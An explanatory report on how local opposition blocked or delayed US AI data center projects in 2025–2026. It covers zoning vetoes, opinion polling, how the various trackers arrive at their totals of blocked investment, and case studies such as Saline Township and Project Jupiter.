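# What local opposition to AI data centers cost the hyperscalers in 2026, and what it means for compute supply

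## What did the April 2026 report say, and how can a town stop a data center?

A data center is a building full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest new ones mainly supply compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Much of the demand comes from hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that build and run very large data centers for their own use and for cloud customers. The industry measures a site's size by its electric power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW). A 200 MW data center at full load draws about as much electricity as 160,000 average American homes, and some planned campuses are ten times as large. In 2025 and 2026, residents near many of the proposed sites organized against them, and local governments began to reject projects.

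In April 2026, Jon Martindale's *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects*, published in Tom's Hardware, described several of these refusals. A small Missouri town had just voted out half its city council over its handling of a data center. Tulsa's council had passed a moratorium (a temporary legal freeze on accepting or approving applications) on new data centers through the end of the year. In San Marcos, Texas, the council had refused to rezone (change the permitted use of) a 200 MW site beside a power station. The developer Cloverleaf Infrastructure had pulled out of a village in Brown County, Wisconsin, where residents declined offers of up to $120,000 an acre. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, the council had decided to put a park on a 22-acre site that had been under consideration for a data center.

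Martindale's article also made two much larger claims without supporting them. According to the headline, "mounting delays are already costing AI hyperscalers billions," and according to the text, half of all planned US data center builds were running late. Martindale wrote that residents had held up tens of billions of dollars in investment, but he didn't estimate what any company had lost. He cited no source for the second claim, and builds can also run late for reasons other than local opposition, such as a lack of transformers.

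A project's announced value is the total investment its developer says it will involve, and most of that is still unspent when a council votes. The San Marcos campus had an announced value of $1.5 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's trade-press article *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*. When the council refused the project, the developer lost what it had already spent on things like land options, engineering studies and lawyers, plus any income it would have earned by opening on time, rather than the full $1.5 billion. The lost computing capacity has to be counted separately. It is up to 200 MW if nobody builds a substitute, and close to nothing if the same customer finds space in another county that year.

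Published totals mostly use announced value. They also tend to combine blocked projects, which a government has refused or a developer has withdrawn or cancelled, with delayed projects, which are still planned but behind their stated schedule or stuck in a dispute. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* reports that Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the research firm 10a Labs, counted $130 billion in blocked and delayed projects in the first quarter of 2026. The same article puts the hyperscalers' projected capital expenditure for 2026 (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment) at more than $690 billion. A company that loses one site can spend the money on another, so the first figure should not be subtracted from the second.

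It is also unclear how many of Martindale's cases involved a hyperscaler. The San Marcos applicant was Highlander SM One LLC, and Cloverleaf finds and prepares sites. In New Brunswick, Data Center Frontier reported that a developer had floated the idea of a small data center but nobody had filed a proposal. Hyperscalers often come in later as tenants or buyers, so a refusal may well affect them eventually, but the article does not trace that link. The situation in Maine, another of its examples, has since changed. The legislature passed a freeze on data centers above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

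### From a field to a running data center

Developers tend to start by looking for a large tract of land close to high-voltage lines, fiber and water. They usually buy an option first, which gives them the right to purchase the land at a set price for a limited time. Many work through a shell company so that landowners don't learn who is buying and raise their prices. In Brown County, the offers came from a Delaware company linked to Cloverleaf. The developer then checks whether the zoning code allows a data center on the site. Farmland zoning often doesn't, so the developer has to apply for a rezoning, which typically requires a review by planning staff, a public hearing and a vote of the city council or county board.

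At the same time, the developer asks the utility for a grid connection, which is an agreement to supply the site with power and to provide the lines, substation and transformers needed to deliver it. The utility studies what it would have to build and who should pay. Where the wait is too long, some companies use on-site power, generated at the data center itself, which reduces or removes the need for the grid.

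The developer then needs permits. Local officials usually issue the building and stormwater permits, and in most places the state issues an air permit for the backup diesel generators. Transformers, switchgear and generators can take years to arrive, so a developer in a hurry orders them before it has every approval. Contractors then put up the buildings, often one at a time over several years. The chips go in last. They are the most expensive part of an AI data center and lose value quickly, so companies don't want to store them unused.

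The pipeline is all planned capacity, from first announcement to construction. It can include projects with no zoning approval, power or customer, which is one reason to be careful with any statistic about the share in trouble.

The cost of a refusal also depends on when it comes. A council has the most control at the zoning stage, when the developer has spent only a small part of the announced value. Once the expensive equipment is on site, the developer usually has the main approvals, and local officials have few ways left to stop the work. A typical local veto therefore costs the developer little compared with the project's announced value. Late reversals are rarer and should cost much more.

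### Where local government can refuse or delay

Rezoning gives a council its strongest veto. The decision is political, so a council that refuses generally does not have to prove that the project would do harm, and American courts are reluctant to overrule it. In Montour County, Pennsylvania, officials refused to rezone land where Talen Energy wanted to expand beyond an already approved Amazon site near the Susquehanna nuclear plant. In San Marcos, more than 100 residents spoke against the campus, whose electricity demand could have reached 2.5 times the city's peak load, and the council voted 5–2 against it. Data Center Frontier described that vote as technically a delay, though one that might force the developer to give up or go elsewhere, so the project could be counted as blocked in one tally and delayed in another.

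If the zoning code already permits data centers on a site, the council may never vote on the project. A town can prevent this by changing the code before anyone applies. New Brunswick did this when its council removed data centers from the uses allowed in a redevelopment plan.

When a site lies outside city limits, the developer may ask the city to annex it, often to get city water and sewer service, and the city can decline. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Natelli Investments withdrew its annexation and rezoning applications for a six-building, 250 MW campus in Wake County, North Carolina. The developer blamed zoning ordinance changes that had delayed construction, but residents had also spent months petitioning and protesting. As with many other withdrawals, it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributed.

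Some zoning codes allow a data center only with a special permit, which officials can refuse or grant with conditions on noise, height or water. Officials normally have to judge permit applications against written criteria, so a refusal without reasons is easier to challenge in court than a refusal to rezone. Cleveland ran that risk when it rejected a permit application for a data center on a 35-acre lot in the Slavic Village neighborhood. The city did not detail its reasons, according to a local report cited by the energy news site Heatmap, although the mayor spoke of serious concerns about hyperscale facilities in residential areas.

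Many developers also ask the city or county for a tax agreement that reduces their property tax for years, which usually requires a vote. If the city or county refuses, the project is still legal, but the site costs more than a rival site in a county that agrees.

A town can delay a data center with a moratorium. Monterey Park, California, began with a 45-day moratorium, while activists gathered roughly 5,000 signatures and pushed for a permanent ban. Officials usually present a moratorium as time for study, but a developer's land option and financing may expire before it ends. By August 2026, more than 530 counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centers, according to a Heatmap Pro count cited in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

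Residents can also act without the council. In some states they can petition for a referendum on a zoning decision. They can vote council members out, as in Missouri, though a new council cannot always undo what the old one approved. And they can sue, often over whether officials followed the required procedure.

The largest case of this last kind is the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, a plan for as many as 37 buildings beside the Manassas battlefield. The county had approved the zoning and spent years defending it in court. In April 2026 its board stopped defending it, and the project lost its zoning approval. Martindale attributed the halt to a collapse in voter support measured by a new poll. But Tom's Hardware's *Virginia voter support for new data centers collapses* shows that the board voted one day before the poll came out, so the published poll can't have influenced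 the board, though public anger may have.

None of these powers reaches the utility's decision on a grid connection, and none of them binds the next county.

### Why residents object

Opponents almost everywhere bring up power bills. They fear that a utility will build lines and substations for a data center and spread the cost over all its customers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found evidence of this in seven states of the PJM grid region. It identified 130 transmission projects from 2024 that served only to connect private data centers, and more than 95% of their combined cost of about $4.3 billion went into general charges that all retail customers pay, as NationofChange reported. Data centers are not the only reason bills have risen. The national average electricity price climbed 21% between November 2020 and November 2022, before the AI boom, according to Heatmap's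 *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*. Still, the share of voters who blame new data centers "a lot" for higher prices rose from 28% in August 2025 to more than half in May 2026.

Residents also object to the water that cooling may use, to noise and generator exhaust, and to the loss of farmland or open space. Many think a town gets little in return, because the construction jobs end and the finished building employs few people. Secrecy makes these objections stronger. In Montour County, and around Edwardsville, Illinois, where Cloverleaf had been surveying sites before filing anything, residents complained about the lack of transparency as well as the projects themselves.

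Which objection appears to matter most depends on how the survey is done. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that when Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, half named the use of resources, with water and energy at 18% each, and about one in five named local quality of life. But in polling described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), support depended more on whether people expected a data center to make their community a better or worse place to live than on any other single factor. A survey experiment in the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* compared reactions to data centers with reactions to warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It suggests that people judge the other three on their own pros and cons but judge data centers by their opinion of the AI industry.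 If that is right, quieter cooling systems or cheaper power tariffs will win over fewer people than developers hope.

Most of this opposition is to harms people expect in the future. Only 23% of Americans think there is or might be a data center near their home, including 8% who are sure of it, according to Fortune (2026). About 38% live within five miles of one.

### How far opinion has moved

The Virginia figures come from the polls furthest apart in time. In late March 2026, the Washington Post and George Mason University's Schar School asked 1,101 registered voters, randomly drawn from the state's voter file, whether they would be comfortable with a new data center in their community. *In this U.S. hot spot for data centers*, by Halper, Clement and colleagues, reported that 35% would, down from 69% of the 1,002 registered voters polled in 2023. Sampling errors of three to four points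 can't explain a 34-point fall. The polls measured comfort, though, which is not quite the same as the "voter support" in Martindale's summary. Voters' views also don't always match the effect of data centers on local finances. Loudoun County has lowered property taxes by 30% over a decade with the help of data center revenue, yet 51% of voters there said the facilities were making their tax bills worse.

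Gallup first asked Americans about data centers in a national survey on March 2–18, 2026. The question described a data center "in your area" that would serve AI technology in the United States, and offered four answers from strongly in favor to strongly opposed. Of all respondents, 71% were opposed (48% strongly) and 27% were in favor. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

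Heatmap Pro, a paid data service with a commercial interest in the subject, has a longer series of polls. Its pollster, Embold Research, contacts registered voters by text message. It has used identical wording four times in a year to ask whether they would support or oppose a data center near where they live. Opposition rose from 42% in August 2025 to 51% in February 2026, about 70% in May (4,118 voters) and 75% in August (2,045 voters).

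The level of opposition is less certain than any one of these polls suggests. In March, Gallup found 71% opposed, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49%. In August, Heatmap Pro found 75% opposed, but *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, reported 46%. Question wording probably explains part of the gap. Gallup's question mentions AI, and only about 2% of its respondents gave no opinion, whereas 28% of ITIF's took neither side. The share in favor was almost the same in both polls, at 27% and 26%, so they differ mainly in how many people opposed data centers rather than taking neither side.

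The direction is much clearer, because pollsters who repeated their own questions all saw opposition grow. Annenberg's figure reached 61% by July. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* shows opposition among likely voters rising from 52% in July to 57% in mid-November. The Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) covers a survey of 10,548 adults in July and August. The share who said data centers are mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby had risen from 30% in January to 49%, a larger increase than for the environment (39% to 54%) or home energy costs (38% to 50%).

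Council members hear a more negative sample of opinion than any of these. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a count in which about 90% of public comments across hundreds of local government meetings were negative. People who speak at hearings are not typical of their town, but they are in the room when the council votes, and they are likely to vote in the next local election.

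## How much planned investment has been blocked or delayed?

For the first quarter of 2026, Heatmap Pro counted 20 cancelled data center projects with an announced value of $41.7 billion. For the same quarter, Data Center Watch counted at least 75 blocked or delayed projects worth about $130 billion. Both counts can be right because Data Center Watch includes projects that have not been cancelled. Both totals depend heavily on which projects each tracker includes, and neither measures money that companies have lost.

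### What each tracker counts

Data Center Watch describes itself as a consulting firm that tracks grassroots opposition and helps clients evaluate the political risks to large projects. It charged $2,500 for a report on the second quarter of 2025, and it sells its project-level data for 2026 at a price given on request.

Data Center Watch's first study, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, was free and lists every project. Researchers searched local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements in 28 states where hyperscalers were planning or developing sites above 50 MW. They counted a withdrawn project as blocked only if the developer had pulled out in response to opposition, and a late project as delayed only if the developer was still seeking approval. By March 2025 they had found six blocked projects worth $18 billion and ten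 delayed projects worth $46 billion. The stated research period begins in May 2024, but the study includes some earlier events. For example, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials in June 2023, and the new board cancelled a $100 million project a month later.

The later totals are larger. Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* gives "at least $156 billion" for 2025, counting only values that developers had disclosed, though the same page also gives $152 billion. Egan's *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States* (2026), citing lead researcher Miquel Vila, reports that the 2025 list had 48 projects, 31 of them cancelled and 17 delayed. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists 75 projects and $130 billion for January to March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects and $68 billion for April to June.

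Heatmap Pro, the paid data service behind some of the opinion polls, keeps a narrower list, counting only cancellations it attributes to local opposition. It found two in 2023, six in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025, 21 of them in the second half of the year, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. The projects canceled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 GW, and the 20 canceled in the first quarter of 2026 another 3.5 GW. Heatmap described an early version of its data on contested projects as preliminary and "likely an undercount."

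Relae, a climate solutions company formerly called Carbon Direct, also runs a public tracker of cancellations. It attributed 16 stopped projects to community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). The planned investment halted that quarter came to an estimated $64 billion (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*), which is coincidentally the same as Data Center Watch's first total.

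Johnson also gives Relae's total for projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 as $271 million, but the figure is almost certainly $271 billion. The total can't be $271 million if $64 billion stopped in one quarter. Even if that amount covered only the 23 projects in the two quarters Johnson compares, it would average about $12 million each, while a modest 50 MW data center near Richmond had an announced value of $500 million.

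Industrial Info Resources sells a database of industrial projects and records those that stop for any reason. In April 2026, it listed 186 data center projects, worth $97.7 billion, as cancelled or on hold among those due to start construction between 2025 and 2027. *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* (Egan, 2026) reports that by July the company listed 353, worth $205 billion, among those due to start between 2026 and 2030. Developers had cancelled 286 of these outright, worth $152 billion. A summary box in the same article gives 351 projects and $250 billion. The $250 billion is probably a typo for $205 billion, since it would make projects on hold worth nearly three times as much, on average, as cancelled ones.

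| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value | Value per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | To March 2025 | Blocked and delayed, with local opposition | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Same | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Same | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| TechSpot, from Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Same | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |
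| Heatmap Pro | January–March 2026 | Cancelled, with local opposition | 20 | $41.7 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Johnson and McLaren, for Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped, with local opposition | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Egan, from Industrial Info | Starts due 2025–2027 | Cancelled or on hold, any cause | 186 | $97.7 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Egan, from Industrial Info | Starts due 2026–2030 | Cancelled or on hold, any cause | 353 | $205 billion | $0.6 billion |

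### Why the totals are so far apart

Most of the gap between Data Center Watch's and Heatmap Pro's estimates seems to come from delays. For 2025, Data Center Watch counted 31 cancelled projects and Heatmap Pro counted 25, which is close for two teams reading local news separately. Delayed projects made up more than 70% of the value in Data Center Watch's first study.

Trackers also have to judge whether opposition caused a cancellation, because developers rarely say so plainly. In Wake County, Natelli Investments blamed zoning changes after months of protest, so trackers could disagree about whether to count that campus. Data Center Watch cautions that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape" of utility capacity, infrastructure, incentives and market conditions. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026),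 written partway through the first quarter, found only four cancellations so far that year in which opposition played a key role, plus four more projects unlikely to go ahead.

Industrial Info avoids the problem by not sorting projects by cause, so its totals include more than the projects stopped by local opposition. Egan lists other causes, including turbine shortages, rising chip prices, and a rival winning the local customer. Industrial Info had counted 12 cancelled projects in Texas by July 2026, while Heatmap Pro's review of 2025 found no cancellations there due to local opposition. The periods differ, but opposition is unlikely to explain most of the 12. The data firm Sightline Climate estimates that as many as half of the world's projects due in 2026 could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) makes clear that this estimate also covers all causes.

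Many projects have no public price, which makes totals too low, possibly by a lot. Three of the 16 projects in Data Center Watch's first study, two of them Amazon's, add nothing to its $64 billion total because their value was not disclosed. For a four-storey data center in Santa Clara, California, the study used the $79 million that the developer GI Partners had paid for the property, which is much less than the data center would cost. In October 2026, after a new survey of public records and financial information, Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put that year's cancellations far above what its first-quarter count had suggested.

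A few very large campuses can also make up most of a total. In the first study, three projects account for 79% of the value: the Digital Gateway in Prince William County ($24.7 billion), a project near Phoenix ($14 billion) and one in Culpeper County, Virginia ($12 billion). The median project with a known price was worth $1.3 billion. Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition* covers the second quarter of 2025, when 20 projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed, almost two-thirds of the value for the whole year. Those projects averaged $4.9 billion each, compared with about $2 billion for the year's other 28. A change in the quarterly dollar total may therefore reflect only a handful of sites, so the number of projects is a better guide to how widespread the opposition is.

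Even the number of projects depends on what counts as one. Industrial Info's projects average around half a billion dollars each, a fraction of the average in other counts. It may list the buildings or phases of a campus separately, and it probably includes more small sites. In April it valued all 32 of its cancelled or stalled projects in Virginia at $13.8 billion, little more than half of what Data Center Watch assigned to the Digital Gateway alone, so it must have left the Gateway out or valued it far lower.

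The growth is real, but Data Center Watch's figures may exaggerate it. Its first study searched 28 states, and by early 2026 it was following opposition groups in 49, so some of the rise from 16 projects to 75 could come from looking in more places. The average value per project fell at the same time, from $4 billion to $1.7 billion, perhaps because opposition had spread to smaller projects or because more of the newer ones had no public price. Still, Heatmap Pro's count of yearly cancellations quadrupled in 2025, and Relae's third-quarter count more than doubled in 2026. Companies that sell advice or data on political risk have a reason to publish large numbers, but Data Center Watch also reported a fall from 75 projects to 45 between the first and second quarters of 2026.

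These lists can't include projects that developers never proposed. According to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August without having received a proposal. If a developer had been considering the town and went elsewhere, no tracker would record it. A fall in the number of blocked projects could therefore mean that opposition has weakened, or that developers have learned which places to avoid.

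### Whether the quarters can be added together

People already add Data Center Watch's totals together. BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*, a summary of a Guardian opinion piece, gives at least 120 projects for the first half of 2026, which is 75 plus 45. Adding all four totals in the table would give 184 projects and $418 billion.

That works only if each project is counted once. A project stuck in court for two years, for example, could be counted in eight successive quarters, which would greatly inflate the sum. Two signs suggest that Data Center Watch counts each project only once. First, Vila's yearly counts were one project in 2023 and 15 in 2024, which add up to the 16 in the first study, so each project seems to be assigned to a single year. Second, the 45 projects in the second quarter of 2026 were more than half of the large projects the group had begun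 tracking that quarter, according to TechSpot. If that is accurate, those 45 were new to the list.

The published method could count some projects twice. When a developer revives a blocked project, Data Center Watch reclassifies it as delayed, but the method does not cover a delayed project that is later blocked. The Digital Gateway, for example, was on the first list as delayed and lost its zoning approval in April 2026. If Data Center Watch entered it again as blocked, its $24.7 billion would make up more than a third of that quarter's $68 billion and would be counted twice in the $418 billion.

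A developer that moves can also appear on the list twice, because a similar proposal at a nearby location counts as a separate project. Provident Realty Advisors dropped a $1.3 billion plan in Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024 after residents objected. That summer it met the same resistance in neighboring Burns Harbor, and it withdrew its petition there in October. Both projects are on the list, though Burns Harbor adds no money, only because Provident had not disclosed a value. Two entries are fair as a measure of opposition, since residents fought the company in both towns. But assuming Provident wanted to build only one of the projects, a value for Burns Harbor would have counted the same investment twice.

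The sum for the first half of 2026, about $198 billion, is probably close to the true total of disclosed values. The $418 billion figure is less reliable. Relae's total since 2024 is much lower, at about $271 billion, even though it runs one quarter later, but Relae may apply a stricter test of what counts as stopped.

### What happened to the first $64 billion

The first study lists $18 billion in blocked projects by name, and $14 billion of that was a plan near Phoenix by a developer called Tract. Tract withdrew the plan in May 2024, when residents of Goodyear and Buckeye pressed officials not to rezone the land. In August it announced a similar project elsewhere in the Buckeye area, this time after talking to the authorities and winning the mayor's support. The study still counts the first plan as blocked, which is correct under its rules. But Tract lost whatever it had spent on the first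 site and at least three months, and if it completes the second project, the region may lose little or no computing capacity.

DC Blox withdrew the 50 MW project near Richmond in November 2024. Three months later, it proposed a building a third of the size on the same site, moved onto land that needed no rezoning. The study still lists the project as blocked, although its own rule counts revived projects as delayed. Without Tract and DC Blox, the blocked projects total $3.3 billion, about 5% of the headline figure, and that includes the $1.3 billion for Chesterton.

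Some of the delayed projects had already won approval. Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a $3 billion, 300 MW campus by three votes to two in October 2024, but the study kept it on the list because opponents were still looking for ways to stop it and the utility had not yet built a substation. In Fort Worth, the city council approved the zoning for a $750 million campus after its zoning commission had voted against it. Santa Clara's council overruled its planning commission and let GI Partners build about five months late. The total includes the full cost of each delayed project, so a five-month delay adds as much as a permanent refusal would.

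Delays can also end badly for the developer. The Digital Gateway, worth more than all six blocked projects together, might have seemed likely to survive when a judge dismissed a lawsuit against its rezoning in October 2024. King George County, Virginia, approved a $6 billion Amazon project with a tax abatement in December 2023. A newly elected board voted in early 2024 to renegotiate the deal, and in April to reconsider the rezoning of more than 500 acres. One such late reversal could cost a company more than several early refusals with the same announced value.

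### Whose projects they were

Amazon owned three of the 16 projects in the first study, including the one in King George County. The other two, in Warrenton and Manassas, Virginia, were projects whose value was not disclosed. Local reports suggested that Google or Meta might eventually use the $12 billion campus in Culpeper County, but the applicant was Culpeper Acquisitions. The study names no hyperscaler, as owner or customer, for the other 12.

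Projects that clearly belonged to a hyperscaler made up $6 billion of the $64 billion (9%), or $18 billion (28%) if the Culpeper reports were right. The true share of projects meant for hyperscalers is probably higher. QTS and Compass, the developers of the Digital Gateway, build data centers to lease to others, and developers often keep their customers' names secret. Some of the 12 may already have had a tenant, but the study doesn't separate those from projects still looking for one. The headline totals for later periods don't separate hyperscalers from developers.

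This matters for Martindale's claim that delays were costing hyperscalers billions. When a developer without a tenant loses a vote, the developer bears the loss. A hyperscaler is affected only if it has to pay more or wait longer to replace space it would have leased there.

### Comparing the totals with what hyperscalers spend

In May 2026 the credit rating agency Moody's raised its forecast of capital expenditure for six companies: Alphabet, Amazon's cloud division, CoreWeave, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. It expected them to spend $785 billion in 2026 and almost $1 trillion in 2027. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the forecast in the Fortune article *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* and wrote that blocked projects equal 8% to 20% of a single year's capital expenditure. The article doesn't show the calculation, but dividing Data Center Watch's $64 billion and $156 billion by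 $785 billion gives those percentages.

The division compares investment planned over several years with one year of spending. Spread evenly over five years, the $156 billion from 2025 would be about $31 billion a year, or 4% of Moody's figure for 2026. Over ten years, it would be 2%. Both investment totals also include delayed projects, which Lichtenberg calls blocked, and most of the named owners of projects in the smaller total are not among Moody's six companies.

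However, the announced value of a developer's project may be well below what everyone involved would eventually have spent on the site, because it seems to exclude the chips that a tenant would install later. The cancellations Heatmap Pro recorded in the first quarter of 2026 come to about $12 billion per GW ($41.7 billion divided by 3.5 GW). The campus in Powhatan County and the original DC Blox plan each come to $10 billion per GW, and San Marcos to $7.5 billion. Those amounts look like the cost of land, buildings, power equipment and cooling alone. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure also includes the chips, which are the most expensive part. A company that loses a site can still put its chips in another building if it can find one with power.

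Industrial Info offers a fairer comparison because it values stopped and planned projects in the same way and over the same years. For 2026–2030, it lists $205 billion of projects cancelled or on hold and 3,146 planned projects worth about $3 trillion. Projects stopped for any reason equal about 11% of the planned ones by number and 7% by value. Cancelled projects average about $530 million, compared with about $950 million for planned ones.

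Companies may not build all of the $3 trillion in projects. Industrial Info doesn't expect all 3,146 to start on schedule, and it considers some of the cancellations normal for a speculative boom. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, told Heatmap that he expects only about 10% of the projects now in progress ever to be completed, Gizmodo reported. If he is roughly right, many of the projects that residents stopped would have failed anyway for lack of power, money or a customer.

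## What happens to a project when residents organise against it?

The history of a single project can sometimes show whether it would have opened if nobody had objected, which national totals can't. In North Carolina a developer withdrew its plan, and in Florida a much larger project was cancelled. A campus in Michigan is under construction even though the township refused it, and one in New Mexico has buildings but no power.

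### Two that stopped: Wake County and Project Jarvis

Natelli Investments wanted to build its 250 MW campus on about 190 acres in Wake County, near the town of Apex. Rogelberg reported that the six buildings would each have been about 70 feet tall. Natelli still needed the town to annex and rezone the land when the company withdrew both applications in early 2026.

Residents had objected to the campus's water use, its effect on air quality and its cost to other utility customers. Natelli blamed zoning changes instead, but the residents' objections may have led to those changes, since officials often rewrite zoning codes in response to complaints.

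Rogelberg names no company that planned to use the campus, so Natelli is the only identifiable loser. Other contested projects had announced values of $7.5 billion to $12 billion per GW. At that rate, the campus would have been announced at about $2 billion to $3 billion, though Natelli probably spent little of that.

Project Jarvis, near Port St. Lucie, Florida, had an announced value of $13.5 billion, about ten times the median in Data Center Watch's first study. At the same range of costs per GW, that would pay for 1.1 to 1.8 GW, or much less if the figure included chips. The announced value doesn't show how much the developer had spent or whether a customer was waiting.

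### Saline Township: refused, then built

The developer Related Digital proposed a data center campus of about 1.4 GW in Saline Township, a rural community of fewer than 2,500 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan. Oracle would be the tenant, and OpenAI would use the computers. In September 2025 the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the farmland. Related Digital and the landowners sued within days.

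American courts rarely overrule a refusal to rezone, but Michigan law gave the developer an unusually good argument. The state's zoning act bars a local government from completely excluding a lawful land use if there is a demonstrated need for it in the community or the surrounding area, unless the community has no suitable place for it. The plaintiffs argued that the township had violated this rule, which lawyers call exclusionary zoning, by allowing no place for a data center within its borders.

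No court decided whether they were right, because the township settled in October 2025. The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement between the two sides that a judge signs and can enforce like any other court order. It let the developer build without winning a new rezoning vote, in return for payments and limits on how it used the site. Michigan residents can force a referendum on an ordinary township zoning change but generally not on a consent judgment, so opponents lost that option too.

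A long court case against a well-funded developer would have been a serious financial risk for such a small township, and a loss might have left it with the data center and none of the conditions. The developer needed only a credible threat of winning, so the case may matter to other small Michigan townships even though it set no legal precedent.

Power supply did not delay the project either. In December 2025 Michigan's utility regulator approved contracts for DTE Energy, the local utility, to supply the campus from the grid. By July 2026 the site was under construction, and *Saline River at center of permit request* (Braddock, 2026) reported that the project was seeking a further permit involving the river.

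Oracle still needed a local tax break from the township, so the board could again influence the project, though it could no longer stop it. Gardner (2026), in *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask*, put the value of the proposed break at $147 million a year and noted that Michigan had created such breaks for manufacturers that employ large numbers of workers. Lee (2026), in *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement*, reported that the board approved the break unanimously on July 14 but capped the abatement at the original project cost of $4.8 billion.

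That cap could be worth a lot to local taxpayers. A week earlier, Braddock (2026) reported in *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break* that the estimated cost was more than $43 billion. If the $147 million was based on that cost and the tax break shrinks in proportion, the cap would cut it to about $16 million a year.

Another common figure for the project is $16 billion. At 1.4 GW, that is about $11 billion per GW, close to what land, buildings and power equipment seem to cost elsewhere. The $43 billion estimate is about $31 billion per GW and probably includes the chips. The original $4.8 billion is only $3.4 billion per GW, which looks too low even for the buildings and their equipment. Two trackers could list the same campus at values that differ by up to a factor of nine, depending on which figures they use.

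Oracle was still trying to win residents over in September. WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026) describes the company's promises to pay its own electricity costs, install battery storage and use a closed cooling system that needs filling with water only once. The campus went ahead with conditions, partly because residents opposed it.

### Project Jupiter: the air permits

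Project Jupiter is a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, near the Texas border. Its on-site power system is meant to supply more than 2 GW, much of it in reserve. STACK Infrastructure is developing the campus with Yucca Growth Infrastructure. Oracle is the tenant, according to its *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026), and the campus is part of Stargate, the data center program that Oracle and OpenAI are building together.

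In 2025, the county approved up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds for Jupiter. New Mexico counties use these bonds to reduce a company's property taxes, and the company arranges the financing and repays it. The money is therefore not public, although News From The States reported that officials had backed spending $165 billion in bonds. Because the figure is a ceiling on what the county may issue, it also shows that announced values can be misleading. If Data Center Watch had entered Jupiter at $165 billion in the first quarter of 2026, the project alone would have exceeded the $130 billion it reported for all 75 projects.

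After the county approved the project, opponents had no local vote left to win. But the developers had chosen on-site power, so they needed the state's permission to run a large power plant and a new pipeline to supply it with gas. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) followed both applications through the official filings. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center capacity.

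The original plan divided the power plant into two microgrids, East and West, each able to run separately from the public grid. Acoma LLC applied for a separate air permit for each in November 2025. For a plant of this type, federal law sets a threshold of 250 tons a year for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. A new plant that exceeds the threshold is a "major source" and must go through a demanding review that includes air quality modeling and requires the best available pollution controls. If the equipment could exceed the threshold, the owner can still get a simpler state permit by accepting an enforceable limit that keeps emissions below it.

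Acoma asked for emissions limits of 248.90 tons for East and 249.97 tons for West, just under the 250-ton threshold for a major source. In December the New Mexico Environment Department returned both applications as incomplete. It had found that East could emit up to 521 tons and West up to 388, and that the proposed limits were too close to 250 to be enforceable. The two limits totaled almost 499 tons, so a single plant with the same emissions would have been a major source.

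The West application listed 34 gas turbines from two manufacturers, with the mix depending on which ones the developers could buy. That made a tight emissions limit harder to defend, because different turbines emit different amounts. The department accepted the applications as complete on January 22, 2026, and aimed to finish its review by April 22.

On March 23 the department moved that date to July 21 and ordered a public hearing, citing the roughly 7,155 public comments it had received and the applicant's upcoming changes to the applications. Opponents had wanted the hearing, and state lawmakers including Representative Angelica Rubio had asked for it. But the department would have needed more time for new applications even if nobody had commented.

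On April 27 the developers withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use Bloom Energy fuel cells, which also run on natural gas but produce electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Expected nitrogen oxide emissions fell to about 37 tons a year, 93% below the combined limits in the old applications. Robin (2026), writing on Oracle's behalf in *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan*, advertised nearly the same cut to residents, about 92%.

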